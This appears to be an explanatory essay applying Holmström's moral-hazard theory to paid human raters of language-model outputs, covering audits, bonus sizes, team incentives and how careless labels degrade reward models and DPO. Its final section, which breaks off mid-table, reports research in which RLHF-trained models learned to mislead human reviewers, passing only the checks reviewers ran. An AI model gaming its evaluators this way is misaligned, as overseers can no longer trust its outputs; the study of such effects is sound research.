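# Principal-agent problems in human feedback for AI training: how pay and monitoring shape the work of raters

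## How AI developers buy human judgements

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human feedback. They pay people to compare, grade, correct or write answers, then use the results to adjust the model. People who do this work are called raters, or annotators in much of the research literature. The company that trains the model is called the developer.

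The developer wants careful judgements, but making them takes the rater time and attention. A judgement that took four minutes of reading and one that took two seconds look the same once they are in the dataset. In economists' terms, the developer is the principal, who pays for the work, and the rater is the agent, who does it. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when the agent chooses how hard to work, in this case how carefully to read, and the principal cannot see the choice. Bengt Holmström analysed arrangements like this in 1979.

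Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe rating work as a principal-agent problem. They recognise that raters can produce poor labels without meaning badly, because they are tired or out of their depth. But in their model they assume that without some check on performance, human nature will lead raters to save effort by answering at random. They did not measure this, and how far it holds for real raters is an open question.

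### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper. The rater sees the question, called the prompt, and two answers from the model. Answer A is four plain lines: blot the stain, rinse with cold water, dab on mild detergent, don't rub. Answer B is longer, friendlier and better laid out, but it recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. The rater picks the answer they judge better, and this choice is called a preference label. The dataset gains one record containing the prompt, both answers and a 1 or a 0 to show which answer won. A rater who reads both answers to the end will pick A, but one who goes by the layout may well pick B, and the record doesn't show how the rater chose.

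Developers ask for comparisons partly because people find them easier than writing a model answer from scratch. But a comparison covers only two answers, and the developer needs a way to score answers that no rater has seen. This is the job of a reward model, a second model trained on preference labels to predict which answer people prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

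P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability of a label for A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. A label for A widens the gap a little, while a label for B narrows it by more, because a label for B had only a 27% chance under the formula.

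In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on the labels, has the main model generate answers, and adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model. The method, DPO, trains the main model directly on the preference labels. It makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as the simpler route, because a good reward model is hard to train and a poor one can spoil the training that follows. The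 rater's task is the same under both methods, and in both cases a careless choice goes into the training data.

### What people still do in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, mostly meant RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) now treats RLHF as one component among several. Where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs, developers have the model learn by trial and error against that check. They also use AI feedback, in which another language model compares responses under instructions written by people. Lambert describes what is left to preference training as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

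Developers still buy ordinary comparisons. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on internal documents, that hundreds of contractors at OpenAI read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Part of their task is to reduce how much the chatbot flatters users and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

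No program can test whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so more recently developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write down what a good one must contain. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of an article from The Verge and New York Magazine called *You Could Be Next*, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do such work. Some write the lists of criteria, known as rubrics, and others grade the rubrics. Others mark chatbot answers against a rubric, write the ideal answer, or spell out each step of reasoning that leads to it. Some have to invent requests that the current model fails at, which one worker called much harder than it sounds.

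Care probably matters more in writing grading criteria than in choosing between two answers, because a careless criterion affects the grade of every answer marked against it, while a careless choice spoils only one record.

### Developers, vendors and raters

Developers usually hire raters through vendors, companies that recruit, manage and pay raters on a developer's behalf. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls these vendors "labor middlemen" and lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, with OpenAI and Meta among their clients. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and Scale AI, another vendor, claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. A single OpenAI project can involve over ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026).

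Raters often know very little about the chain they work in. In the 凤凰网 account, managers call the developer only "the client", projects have code names, and a rater who works out who the client is is not allowed to tell even a colleague. Finished work goes to other raters for review. One contractor joined a project to write example questions and ideal answers. She never learned whose model she was training or what the data was for, and the project stopped without warning two days after she started.

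The developer cannot easily see how well the vendor checks its raters, and the vendor cannot see how carefully each rater reads. The reviewers are contractors too, so their care is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that a company that hires experts to inspect labels must then assess those experts as well.

AI developers commonly pay raters per item or by the hour. Payment per item rewards speed, since a rater who halves the time spent on each comparison doubles their hourly earnings. An hourly wage removes that reason to rush, but it also pays raters for time they waste. Some schemes therefore add a bonus for raters whose work passes a check. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study such a scheme in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The rater always receives the base pay, but gets the bonus only if a sample of their labels looks good enough.

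Real contracts can combine features of hourly pay and pay per task. Mercor pays its raters by the hour, but software logs their time to the second, and they may lose pay for minutes it classes as unproductive. Tasks also have time allowances, and one retail specialist's fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. An hourly wage works much like a price per task when each task has a fixed allowance and raters risk removal for exceeding it.

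It can also lead workers to hide work from the principal, whereas the simple model of moral hazard has them hiding idleness. A television writer on the same platform switched off the timer while he read his instructions, and again when a task ran over, and worked unpaid so that he would look fast enough to be kept on.

### The care level

To reason about pay and checks, it helps to have a number for diligence. Liu and colleagues use one they write as η (eta), the rater's care level, which runs from 0 to 1. With probability η the rater judges a pair properly, and otherwise the label is a coin flip. If p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first answer, then

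P(label = 1) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If nine in ten careful raters would choose the cold-water answer for the wool jumper, then p = 0.9. A rater with η = 1 picks that answer 90% of the time. At η = 0.5 the rate is 70%, and at η = 0 it is 50%, whatever the answers contain.

Some raters are at the bottom of this scale. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox about picking at random with "zero attention" to the answers, and about picking the worst answer on purpose. The random choices match η = 0 almost exactly. The model can't represent the deliberately bad choices, because a rater who reads carefully and then reverses the verdict would need a negative care level.

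The formula is also crude in that it treats carelessness as all or nothing and applies the same η to every pair, although a tired rater is more likely to skip long answers than short ones. Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions gives an alternative in which carelessness shrinks the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two versions give the same results for a perfectly careful or perfectly careless rater, but differ a good deal for raters in between.

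When two answers are five points apart, careful raters pick the better one 99% of the time. A rater at half care picks it about 75% of the time under the coin-flip model and about 92% of the time under the shrinking-gap model. The coin-flip model suits a rater who leaves half the pairs unread, while the shrinking-gap model better describes one who skims everything but still notices obvious problems. Neither model fits supervised fine-tuning, where raters write or improve answers, and there the same paper treats care as raising the average quality of what the rater writes.

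### Why this differs from labelling images

Paying people to label data is older than chatbots, and much of the established practice comes from image classification. If a photograph shows a cat and the rater has typed "dog", the rater is wrong, and a handful of such errors is good evidence of carelessness. Honest raters can disagree about which of two answers is better, so disagreement is weaker evidence of carelessness there. Suppose answer B had given sound advice at greater length. Some careful people would still prefer the four plain lines, others would prefer the explanation, and p might be close to 0.5.

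In the care-level formula, the term containing η vanishes at p = 0.5, so a fully careful rater's labels have the same odds as coin flips. At other values of p, the effects of care and strength of preference are still mixed together. A 70% preference for the first answer could come from careful raters who mildly prefer it, or from half-careful raters judging a clear case.

Close calls seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined four public preference datasets and found that most pairs in three of them had no clear preference. The exact proportions are somewhat uncertain because the analysis relied partly on preference models' predictions instead of having many people judge the same pair.

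Developers cannot judge individual raters by how well the finished language model performs. Some earlier research on buying training data did tie pay to the accuracy of the resulting model, but language model developers pool the labels of many raters and mix in data from other sources, including answers and judgements generated by AI. Suppose a pool of a million labels has an average care level of 0.9, and one rater contributed a thousand of them. If that rater flipped a coin every time, the average would fall to 0.8991. No test of the finished model could detect that change, let alone trace it to a person.

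The signal is also poor because it arrives only after training has finished and consists of dozens of separate measurements of a model that many other decisions have shaped. Raters can work out for themselves that their own labels have little effect on it. The contractor who chose at random doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. A developer that wants to pay for care therefore has to base payment on something it can observe about each rater separately, which usually means inspecting a sample of their labels.

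## Holmström's model worked through for one rater

A developer that pays on an inspected sample has to decide how much to pay for a good result and how much for a bad one. Economists usually approach that decision with the model in Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). His examples are a machine repairman, farm workers and insured drivers, but the mathematics does not depend on the occupation. Here the job is one batch of comparisons done by one rater.

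### The order of moves and the two constraints

The developer first offers a contract that sets the pay w(x) for every possible result x. The rater accepts or refuses. A rater who accepts then chooses a level of care, a, which the developer never sees. Care and luck produce the result x, and the developer pays w(x).

In Holmström's original model, x is money, such as the earnings from the repaired machine, and the two sides divide it. Nobody can trace money to one rater's labels, so here x is the result of an audit: someone rechecks part of the batch, and the rater passes or fails. The formulas stay the same as long as the developer cares only about average cost.

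Luck affects the audit, so a careful rater sometimes fails and a careless one sometimes passes. Following the economist James Mirrlees, Holmström treats the agent's choice of care level a as a choice of the probability f(x|a) of each result x. In the examples below, a careful rater passes with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.5.

The developer looks for the contract that leaves it best off, subject to two constraints:

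Participation: E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ U

Incentive: E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a′] − c(a′), for every other care level a′

E is the average over possible results, u converts money into satisfaction (utility), c(a) is the burden on the rater of taking care a, and U is the value of the rater's outside option, which is whatever they would do instead. The participation constraint ensures that the rater takes the job. The incentive constraint ensures that, once hired, the rater does best by taking the care the developer wants.

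If the developer could observe how carefully the rater works, it could require careful work in the contract and ignore the incentive constraint. This first-best contract would pay the rater a flat wage for careful work. The second-best is the cheapest contract that satisfies both constraints. Holmström proved that it is strictly worse than the first-best when the rater dislikes risk and every result is possible at every level of care.

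His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), gives three cases where the difference disappears: luck plays no part, the agent doesn't mind risk, or some results are impossible for anyone who did the work properly. The last case would need an audit that careful raters never fail, which is hard to design when careful people disagree about the right label.

### A rater who cannot be fined

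The first case is a rater who cares only about average pay, not risk. Careful work on a batch takes time and attention that the rater values at $10, and the rater's outside option is worth $5. If the developer could see whether the rater worked carefully, it would pay a flat $15.

The developer can base pay only on the audit, so it sets one payment for a pass and another for a fail. Care raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the rater's expected pay by 0.4 times the difference between the two payments. This gain must at least cover the $10 cost of care, so the smallest workable difference is 10/0.4, or $25. Jiang's lecture slides, *Models of agency problems*, give the general rule that the smallest difference is the cost of care divided by the amount that care adds to the chance of a good result.

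The developer could in principle keep its average cost at $15 by paying $17.50 after a pass and charging the rater $7.50 after a fail, since 0.9 × 17.50 − 0.1 × 7.50 = 15. But hardly anyone would accept a job in which a failed audit means owing the company money, and limited liability rules out such a charge. The lowest possible payment after a fail is then zero, so the payment after a pass must be $25. Expected pay is 0.9 × 25, or $22.50. Subtracting $10 for care leaves the rater with $12.50, which exceeds the outside option by a rent of $7.50.

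The rent exists because a rater who skips the reading still passes half the time and collects 0.5 × 25 = $12.50 on average for no effort. Careful work has to be worth at least that much to the rater, so the rent depends heavily on how often careless raters pass. If they passed 30% of the time instead of 50%, the bonus would fall to $16.67, expected pay would be $15, and the rent would be zero.

A noisier audit raises the developer's cost. Suppose careful raters pass only 70% of the time and careless ones still pass 50%. Care now adds 0.2 to the chance of passing, so the bonus doubles to $50. Expected pay is $35 and the rent is $20. The work and the rater are the same, but the developer pays more than twice the first-best cost because its audit is poor.

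When care adds too little value, the developer may do better not to ask for it and to buy a careless batch for a flat $5. If the developer could observe care directly, it would pay for care that added more than $10 to the value of a batch. With the 90/50 audit, that threshold rises to $17.50, and with the 70/50 audit it rises to $30. A developer that values care at $15 a batch would therefore knowingly buy careless labels with either audit, even though care is worth more to it than it costs the rater. Some poor labels may result from this calculation rather than from anyone's mistake.

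Auditing less often doesn't raise the wage bill for a rater like this one. If the developer audits a random half of the batches and pays only for an audited pass, it has to offer $50 per audited pass, but it pays out half as often. Expected pay is still 0.45 × 50 = $22.50, and the developer saves half the cost of auditing. Few real raters, though, would be indifferent between the two arrangements.

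### A rater who dislikes risk

Holmström assumed a risk-averse agent, one who prefers a steady $16 to a gamble that averages $16. A simple utility function with this property is u = √w, where w is the wage. A sure $16 gives this rater 4 units of satisfaction, while an even chance of $0 or $32 gives only about 2.8. Suppose that taking care lowers the rater's satisfaction by 1 unit and that the outside option gives 3 units. If the employer can see whether the rater takes care, the lowest wage the rater will accept for careful work satisfies √w − 1 = 3, so the first-best wage is $16.

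Under the 90/50 audit, both constraints hold exactly. The incentive constraint requires a pass to give 1/0.4 = 2.5 more units of satisfaction than a fail, and the participation constraint requires an average of 4 units. If F is the satisfaction after a fail, then F + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4, so F = 1.75 and a pass must give 4.25. Squaring these values gives pay of $3.06 after a fail and $18.06 after a pass. Expected pay is 0.9 × 18.06 + 0.1 × 3.06, or $16.56.

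With the 70/50 audit, the gap has to be 1/0.2 = 5 units. The same steps give 0.5 units after a fail and 5.5 after a pass.

| | Care visible | 90/50 audit | 70/50 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after a pass | $16.00 (flat) | $18.06 | $30.25 |
| Pay after a fail | $16.00 (flat) | $3.06 | $0.25 |
| Expected pay | $16.00 | $16.56 | $21.25 |

The extra $0.56 under the better audit is a risk premium. Unlike the $7.50 rent, it leaves the rater no better off, because it only makes up for the uncertainty of the pay. After subtracting the effort of care, the rater ends up with 3 units of satisfaction, the same as from refusing the job. The premium rises with the square of the gap in satisfaction, and halving the difference that care makes to the audit raises it from $0.56 to $5.25.

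According to the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, a premium of this kind can make effort not worth buying even where it would be worthwhile under the first-best. For this rater, a flat $9 buys a careless batch. A careful batch costs the developer $7 more if it can observe the rater's care, $7.56 more with the good audit, and $12.25 more with the poor one.

### How pay follows the evidence

With two results and two care levels, the constraints alone give the answer. For the general case, with any number of possible results, Holmström derived a condition that the best contract has to satisfy. For a developer that doesn't mind risk, it is

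1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x|a)/f(x|a)

On the left, u′(w) is the extra satisfaction the rater gets from one more dollar when pay is w. Its reciprocal, 1/u′(w), is the cost in dollars of giving the rater one more unit of satisfaction. For u = √w this cost is 2√w, which is $8 at a wage of $16. The cost rises with the wage, so pay is higher whenever the right-hand side is larger.

λ is the cost of the participation constraint. In the example it equals 8, meaning that a small improvement in the rater's outside option would raise expected pay at a rate of $8 per unit. If λ stood alone on the right, pay would be the same for every result, and the rater would get a flat $16.

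The fraction f_a/f measures how informative a result x is about the rater's care. The numerator, f_a, is the change in the probability of x when care rises slightly, and dividing by f expresses that change relative to the probability of x. The fraction is positive for results that care makes more likely and negative for results that care makes less likely. A statistician estimating an unknown level of care from x would compute the same fraction.

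μ is the cost of the incentive constraint, or how fast expected pay would fall if the rater needed less persuading. Holmström proved that μ is greater than zero in his model. Pay must therefore vary with the evidence, and even under the best contract the developer would still like more care than it is getting.

With only two care levels, the fraction becomes one minus the ratio of the careless rater's chance of an audit result to the careful rater's. Under the 90/50 audit, that is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44 for a pass and 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4 for a fail. Since μ is 1.125 here, the right-hand side is 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 after a pass and 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 after a fail. Setting these equal to 2√w gives √w = 4.25 for a pass and 1.75 for a fail, the same contract as before. Under the 70/50 audit, μ rises to 10.5.

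The condition also explains why a pass adds only $2.06 to the flat wage while a fail takes away $12.94. Careful raters pass 1.8 times as often as careless ones, but careless raters fail five times as often as careful ones, so a pass is only mild evidence of care while a fail is strong evidence of carelessness.

Holmström points out that the developer knows its contract makes care worthwhile, so in the model a failed audit is bad luck and the developer can infer nothing from it. The rater loses the money anyway, because care would not have been worthwhile unless the contract had set the deduction in advance. A rater who worked carefully and still failed could reasonably call the deduction unfair.

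### Time on task and batch difficulty

A developer usually knows more than the audit result. It may have a log of the time spent on each comparison or know which batches were hard. Under the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell proved independently in 1979, a second signal y is worth adding to the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x carries. Formally, y is worthless when the joint probability f(x, y|a) splits into one factor that depends on x and a and another that depends only on x and y.

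Even a very noisy signal of a rater's care has some value if it is free to collect, because the developer can attach a small enough payment to it. But a signal can matter a great deal to the developer and still have no place in the contract.

Holmström applied his analysis to insurance. If careful driving makes accidents less likely but doesn't affect how bad they are, a risk-neutral insurer should charge the driver a fixed deductible and pay for the rest of the damage. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't dock a rater's pay more for a wrong label on a medical question than for one on a jumper just because the harm is greater. The size of the harm matters only if it is also evidence of how the rater worked.

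Time on task seems at first to pass the test. If a timing log flags as rushed 10% of careful batches and 30% of careless ones from the risk-neutral rater in the earlier example, independently of the audit, the developer can pay the bonus only for batches that pass the audit and aren't flagged. Careful work then earns the bonus with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and careless work with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The bonus can fall from $25 to $21.74 and expected pay to $17.61, so even this fairly weak signal cuts the rent from $7.50 to $2.61.

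But a careless rater can leave the page open and do something else, which makes careless batches look as unhurried in the log as careful ones. Suppose the log then flags 10% of careful batches and 10% of careless ones. The developer has to raise the bonus to $27.78 to keep the same incentive, and expected pay returns to $22.50. A risk-averse rater is worse off than with no log, since pay now also depends on whether the log happens to flag the batch. In Holmström's 1979 model the agent makes a single choice and cannot fake a signal, so the calculation needs to use the flag rates that will hold once raters know their pay depends on the log.

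Batch difficulty is different because the rater doesn't control it. On its own it isn't evidence of how careful the rater was, but it changes how the audit result should be interpreted. In Holmström's example, a repairman's machine can break down because of a part he maintains or because of one he has no influence over. The best contract pays him more for the same running time if the part outside his control caused the breakdown.

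For the rater with u = √w, suppose half of the batches are easy and half are hard. Careful raters pass 95% of the easy batches and 85% of the hard ones, while careless raters pass half of each. The average pass rates are still 90% and 50%, so a contract that ignores difficulty costs $16.56 as before. The best contract that uses difficulty pays a little over $17 after any pass, $9.65 after a failed hard batch and 31 cents after a failed easy one. It lowers the expected cost to $16.38, removing about a third of the risk premium.

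This contract works only if the rater chooses how much care to take before learning how hard the batch is. A rater who sees at once that a batch is hard loses little by skimming it, because the contract penalizes failure less on hard batches. Holmström extended his model to agents who learn about the difficulty of a task after signing. In the example, the contract must then reward care enough on each kind of batch separately. Expected pay rises to $16.64 if the contract takes difficulty into account and $16.73 if it doesn't, so information about difficulty still saves money, but much less than before.

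The developer needs a measure of difficulty and could use other raters' pass rate on the same batch. Holmström likewise argues in his lecture that comparing agents helps to separate luck from effort when they all face the same conditions.

### Paying everyone on the finished model

A developer might prefer to give raters a share of the finished model's value instead of auditing them. Suppose 10,000 raters share that value equally, and one careful batch adds $40 to it. The rater who did the batch gets $40/10,000, or less than half a cent, for care that cost them $10, so each rater does better by leaving the care to the others.

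Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that changing the shares does not solve this problem. Border (2004) works through the argument in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*. Roughly, for a rater to take the efficient amount of care, slacking that costs the team a dollar should cost that rater a dollar. Since nobody can tell who slacked, everyone's pay has to fall by a dollar whenever the team's output does. With 10,000 raters, total pay must then fall by $10,000 when output falls by $1, which is impossible under a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces.

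A team can produce efficiently if someone outside it keeps the money when results are poor, and Holmström gives the principal this role. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed payment, larger than the cost of their effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. If one member slacks, everyone loses the whole payment, including the slacker.

Both results assume that team output depends on effort alone, but a finished language model's performance also depends on luck. Suppose, generously, that one rater's care on one batch raises the chance that the model reaches its target from 0.8999 to 0.9. By the rule from the first example, the bonus must be the $10 cost of care divided by 0.0001, or $100,000. Expected pay would be $90,000 per rater for a single batch, or $900 million for 10,000 raters. Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that,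 even in theory, the threat to withhold everything doesn't generally achieve the first-best for risk-averse teams.

An audit of one rater's labels avoids these problems because the rater's care changes the result by tens of percentage points. In this example, care affects even the poor 70/50 audit 2,000 times as strongly as it affects the finished model.

### Where rating work strains the assumptions

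In Holmström's model, both sides agree on the probabilities. For the $25 bonus to work, the rater has to believe that care raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. Many raters are told very little about how their work is checked. A rater who thinks careful work passes 60% of the time and careless work 50% values care at only 0.1 × $25 = $2.50, and has no reason to spend $10 on it. A developer that keeps its checks secret to stop raters gaming them may therefore get less care for its money.

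The model also assumes that the developer knows what care costs the rater. Suppose it costs some raters $10 a batch and others $15, perhaps because they read more slowly, and the developer cannot tell them apart. The $25 bonus makes care worth $10, so the second group will be careless. With a bonus of $37.50, everyone would take care, but expected pay would rise to $33.75 and the first group's rent to $18.75. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study sellers who have both hidden costs and hidden effort. They find that the best contract always mixes features from the two separate problems, even when effort and production are technically unrelated.

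Some poor labels come from a lack of skill or guidance rather than a choice to make little effort. If a rater can't tell which of two legal arguments is sound, even careful reading may leave the chance of passing at 0.5. Care then adds nothing to expected pay, so no bonus will improve the labels. The developer needs a different rater or better instructions.

The model's assumption of self-interest is probably weaker than it looks, because it allows for people who like doing a job well. In his lecture, Holmström assumes only that people dislike additional effort beyond some base level. A rater who would read carefully anyway needs no bonus, and paying one only adds risk and expense. How many raters are like that, and on which tasks, is an empirical question. The model also treats care as the rater's only choice, although real raters have to balance care against speed.

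The single-period assumption is the easiest to improve on. Holmström noted in 1979 that repetition reduces the role of luck and makes slacking easier to detect. Raters do many batches, so suppose the developer judges ten at a time. It pays a base of $14.25 and a bonus of $146 to anyone who passes at least eight of the ten audits. A rater who always takes care gets the bonus 93% of the time, and one who never does gets it about 5% of the time. Skipping care on even one batch costs slightly over $10 in expected bonus, so the risk-neutral rater does better by taking care. Expected pay is $150 for ten batches, exactly the first-best, compared with $225 under separate $25 bonuses. Repeated work also lets the developer threaten dismissal.

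The scheme works only if the rater doesn't see the audit results along the way. Of those who work carefully, 43% will pass the first eight audits, and if they know this, they can stop trying for the last two batches. Anyone who has already failed three has lost the bonus and can stop trying too. Holmström describes salespeople who do the same with monthly targets, pushing sales into the next month once they have hit the target or can no longer reach it. In 1987, he and Paul Milgrom showed that, under particular assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, the best contract for someone who can adjust effort as they go is linear, so each success earns the same amount whatever came before. Paying $25 for every pass is linear, but ten batches then cost $225 again.

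## What careless and hurried labels do to the trained model

The examples so far assumed a value for care, such as $15 a batch. Its value to a developer depends on how much worse the trained model gets without it, and that depends on what raters do when they aren't reading carefully. The developer can make up for random picks with more labels and a simple correction, but more labels don't help if raters skim and pick whichever answer looks better.

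### Random choices shrink the score gap

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. At a care level of 0.7, the recorded rate is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 71%. Most labels still favor A, but the reward model learns only from the recorded rate. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the gap falls from 1.39 at odds of 80 to 20 to 0.90 at odds of 71 to 29.

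The gap shrinks most where the right choice is clearest. If 99% of careful raters would reject an answer, the gap should be 4.60, but at a care level of 0.7 it is 1.68. Coin flips favour the worse answer in 15% of all labels, however bad it is, so no pair can have a gap above 1.73. The gap in the 99% case is then less than twice the gap in the 80% case, when careful labels would make it more than three times as large, so training discourages terrible answers less strongly than it should.

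Buying more labels doesn't restore the gap by itself, since even with a million labels the recorded rate would still be about 71%. But a developer that knows the care level can recover the original rate. The recorded rate is 21 points above 50%, and dividing 21 by the care level of 0.7 gives 30, so the original rate is 80%.

Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies any random error in the recorded rate. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/0.7², or twice as many, to get the same precision. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/η², so raters at a care level of 0.5 must supply four times as many labels as perfectly careful ones, and raters at 0.2 must supply 25 times as many. In the 80% example, the exact figure is 2.6 rather than 2, because a rate of 71% is a little noisier than a rate of 80%.

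In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) built the same correction into DPO, which uses no separate reward model. They assumed that a known share of labels, ε, record the opposite of the true preference. If careless labels are coip flips, half of them are wrong, so 1 − 2ε equals the care level η. At a care level of 0.7, the corrected method multiplies the penalty for each recorded label by 1.21 and subtracts 0.21 times the penalty for the opposite label. On average, the result equals the penalty under error-free labels. For a simplified class of language models, they proved that the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as it would with clean labels.

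They also tested the correction on a model that writes positive film reviews, after reversing 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the error rate before applying the correction.

The 1/η² rule gives a rough limit on how much more a developer should pay for careful labels. A label from a rater with η = 0.9 is worth (0.9/0.6)², or 2.25, times as much as one from a rater with η = 0.6, so a developer shouldn't pay more than 2.25 times as much for it.

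The rule also implies that labels given without reading are worse than missing ones. The pool of a million labels from the first section has an average care level of 0.9. If one rater flips a coin for a thousand of them, the whole pool is worth about 808,400 perfectly careful labels. If the developer could identify and discard those thousand, the rest would be worth about 809,200.

### How much random error training tolerates

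Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the trained model in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. To control the error rate exactly, they took their correct labels from a model with 11 billion parameters, which they had trained on human preferences. A much smaller model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and counted how often its new answers outscored its old ones. They ran the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue.

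When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, training made the model worse.

When raters' care fell from 1 to 0.4, the result got moderately worse, while a fall from 0.2 to 0 ruined it. Liu and colleagues use this curve to show why annotation quality matters to a developer. It also helps explain why developers accept mediocre labels. The curve describes the whole pool of raters, so a developer whose raters average 0.8 loses little if the average slips to 0.7.

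Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences conflicted with the reference labels. Careful people also disagree, so these rates don't imply a care level of 0.26 to 0.62.

Later experiments mostly confirm this tolerance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. A model trained on clean labels scored 0.843. Scores fell to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, barely above chance, when all were. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions. Performance followed the same overall trend as with clean labels, although less closely, and the researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

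Errors are probably not spread evenly across the data, though all of the above assumes they are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement in preference data is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose raters properly judge every short pair but only a fifth of the long ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Their average care level is then 0.6. Applying the 1/η² rule to that average gives about three times as many labels, but the long pairs need 25 times as many.

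*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a version of DPO that estimates the chance of a wrong label separately for each item. In theory, with enough data, it reaches the same solution as training on clean labels. Developers can also discard doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues found that this didn't help against random errors, which are as common in easy pairs as in hard ones. It did help when errors clustered in close calls, even when they discarded more than half of the data. But they identified the close calls using scores from the large model that had supplied the correct labels, and developers don't have such scores.

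### When hurried raters make the same mistake

Hurried raters may use a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, instead of choosing at random. In the wool jumper example, 90% of careful raters would choose the shorter answer, which is correct. If raters read half of the pairs properly and pick the longer answer in the rest, the correct answer gets only 45% of the labels (0.5 × 0.9). If they flipped a coin for the rest instead, it would get 70%.

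Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the 45% figure. Correcting for coin flips would make the error worse, because the correction would assume that random answers had pulled the figure toward 50% and would put the true figure at 40%. The raters also wouldn't look careless, since people who use the same shortcut tend to agree with each other.

Some evidence suggests that unreliable judgements lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. On average, the less consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing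 highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

This pattern may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain it. Some of them may have had no settled opinion to report.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that when raters share a stressful workload, it might also shift their judgements in the same direction. Averaging their labels would not remove such a shift, and checks on whether raters agree might not reveal it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it.

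### A model that learned what reviewers miss

Training on people's judgements can teach a model to make errors that people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each passage question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program.

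For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements people had made of similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from visitors to a public chatbot comparison site. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how reviewers checked them. Because reviewers in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

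The table shows how often people accepted an output as correct when it was wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
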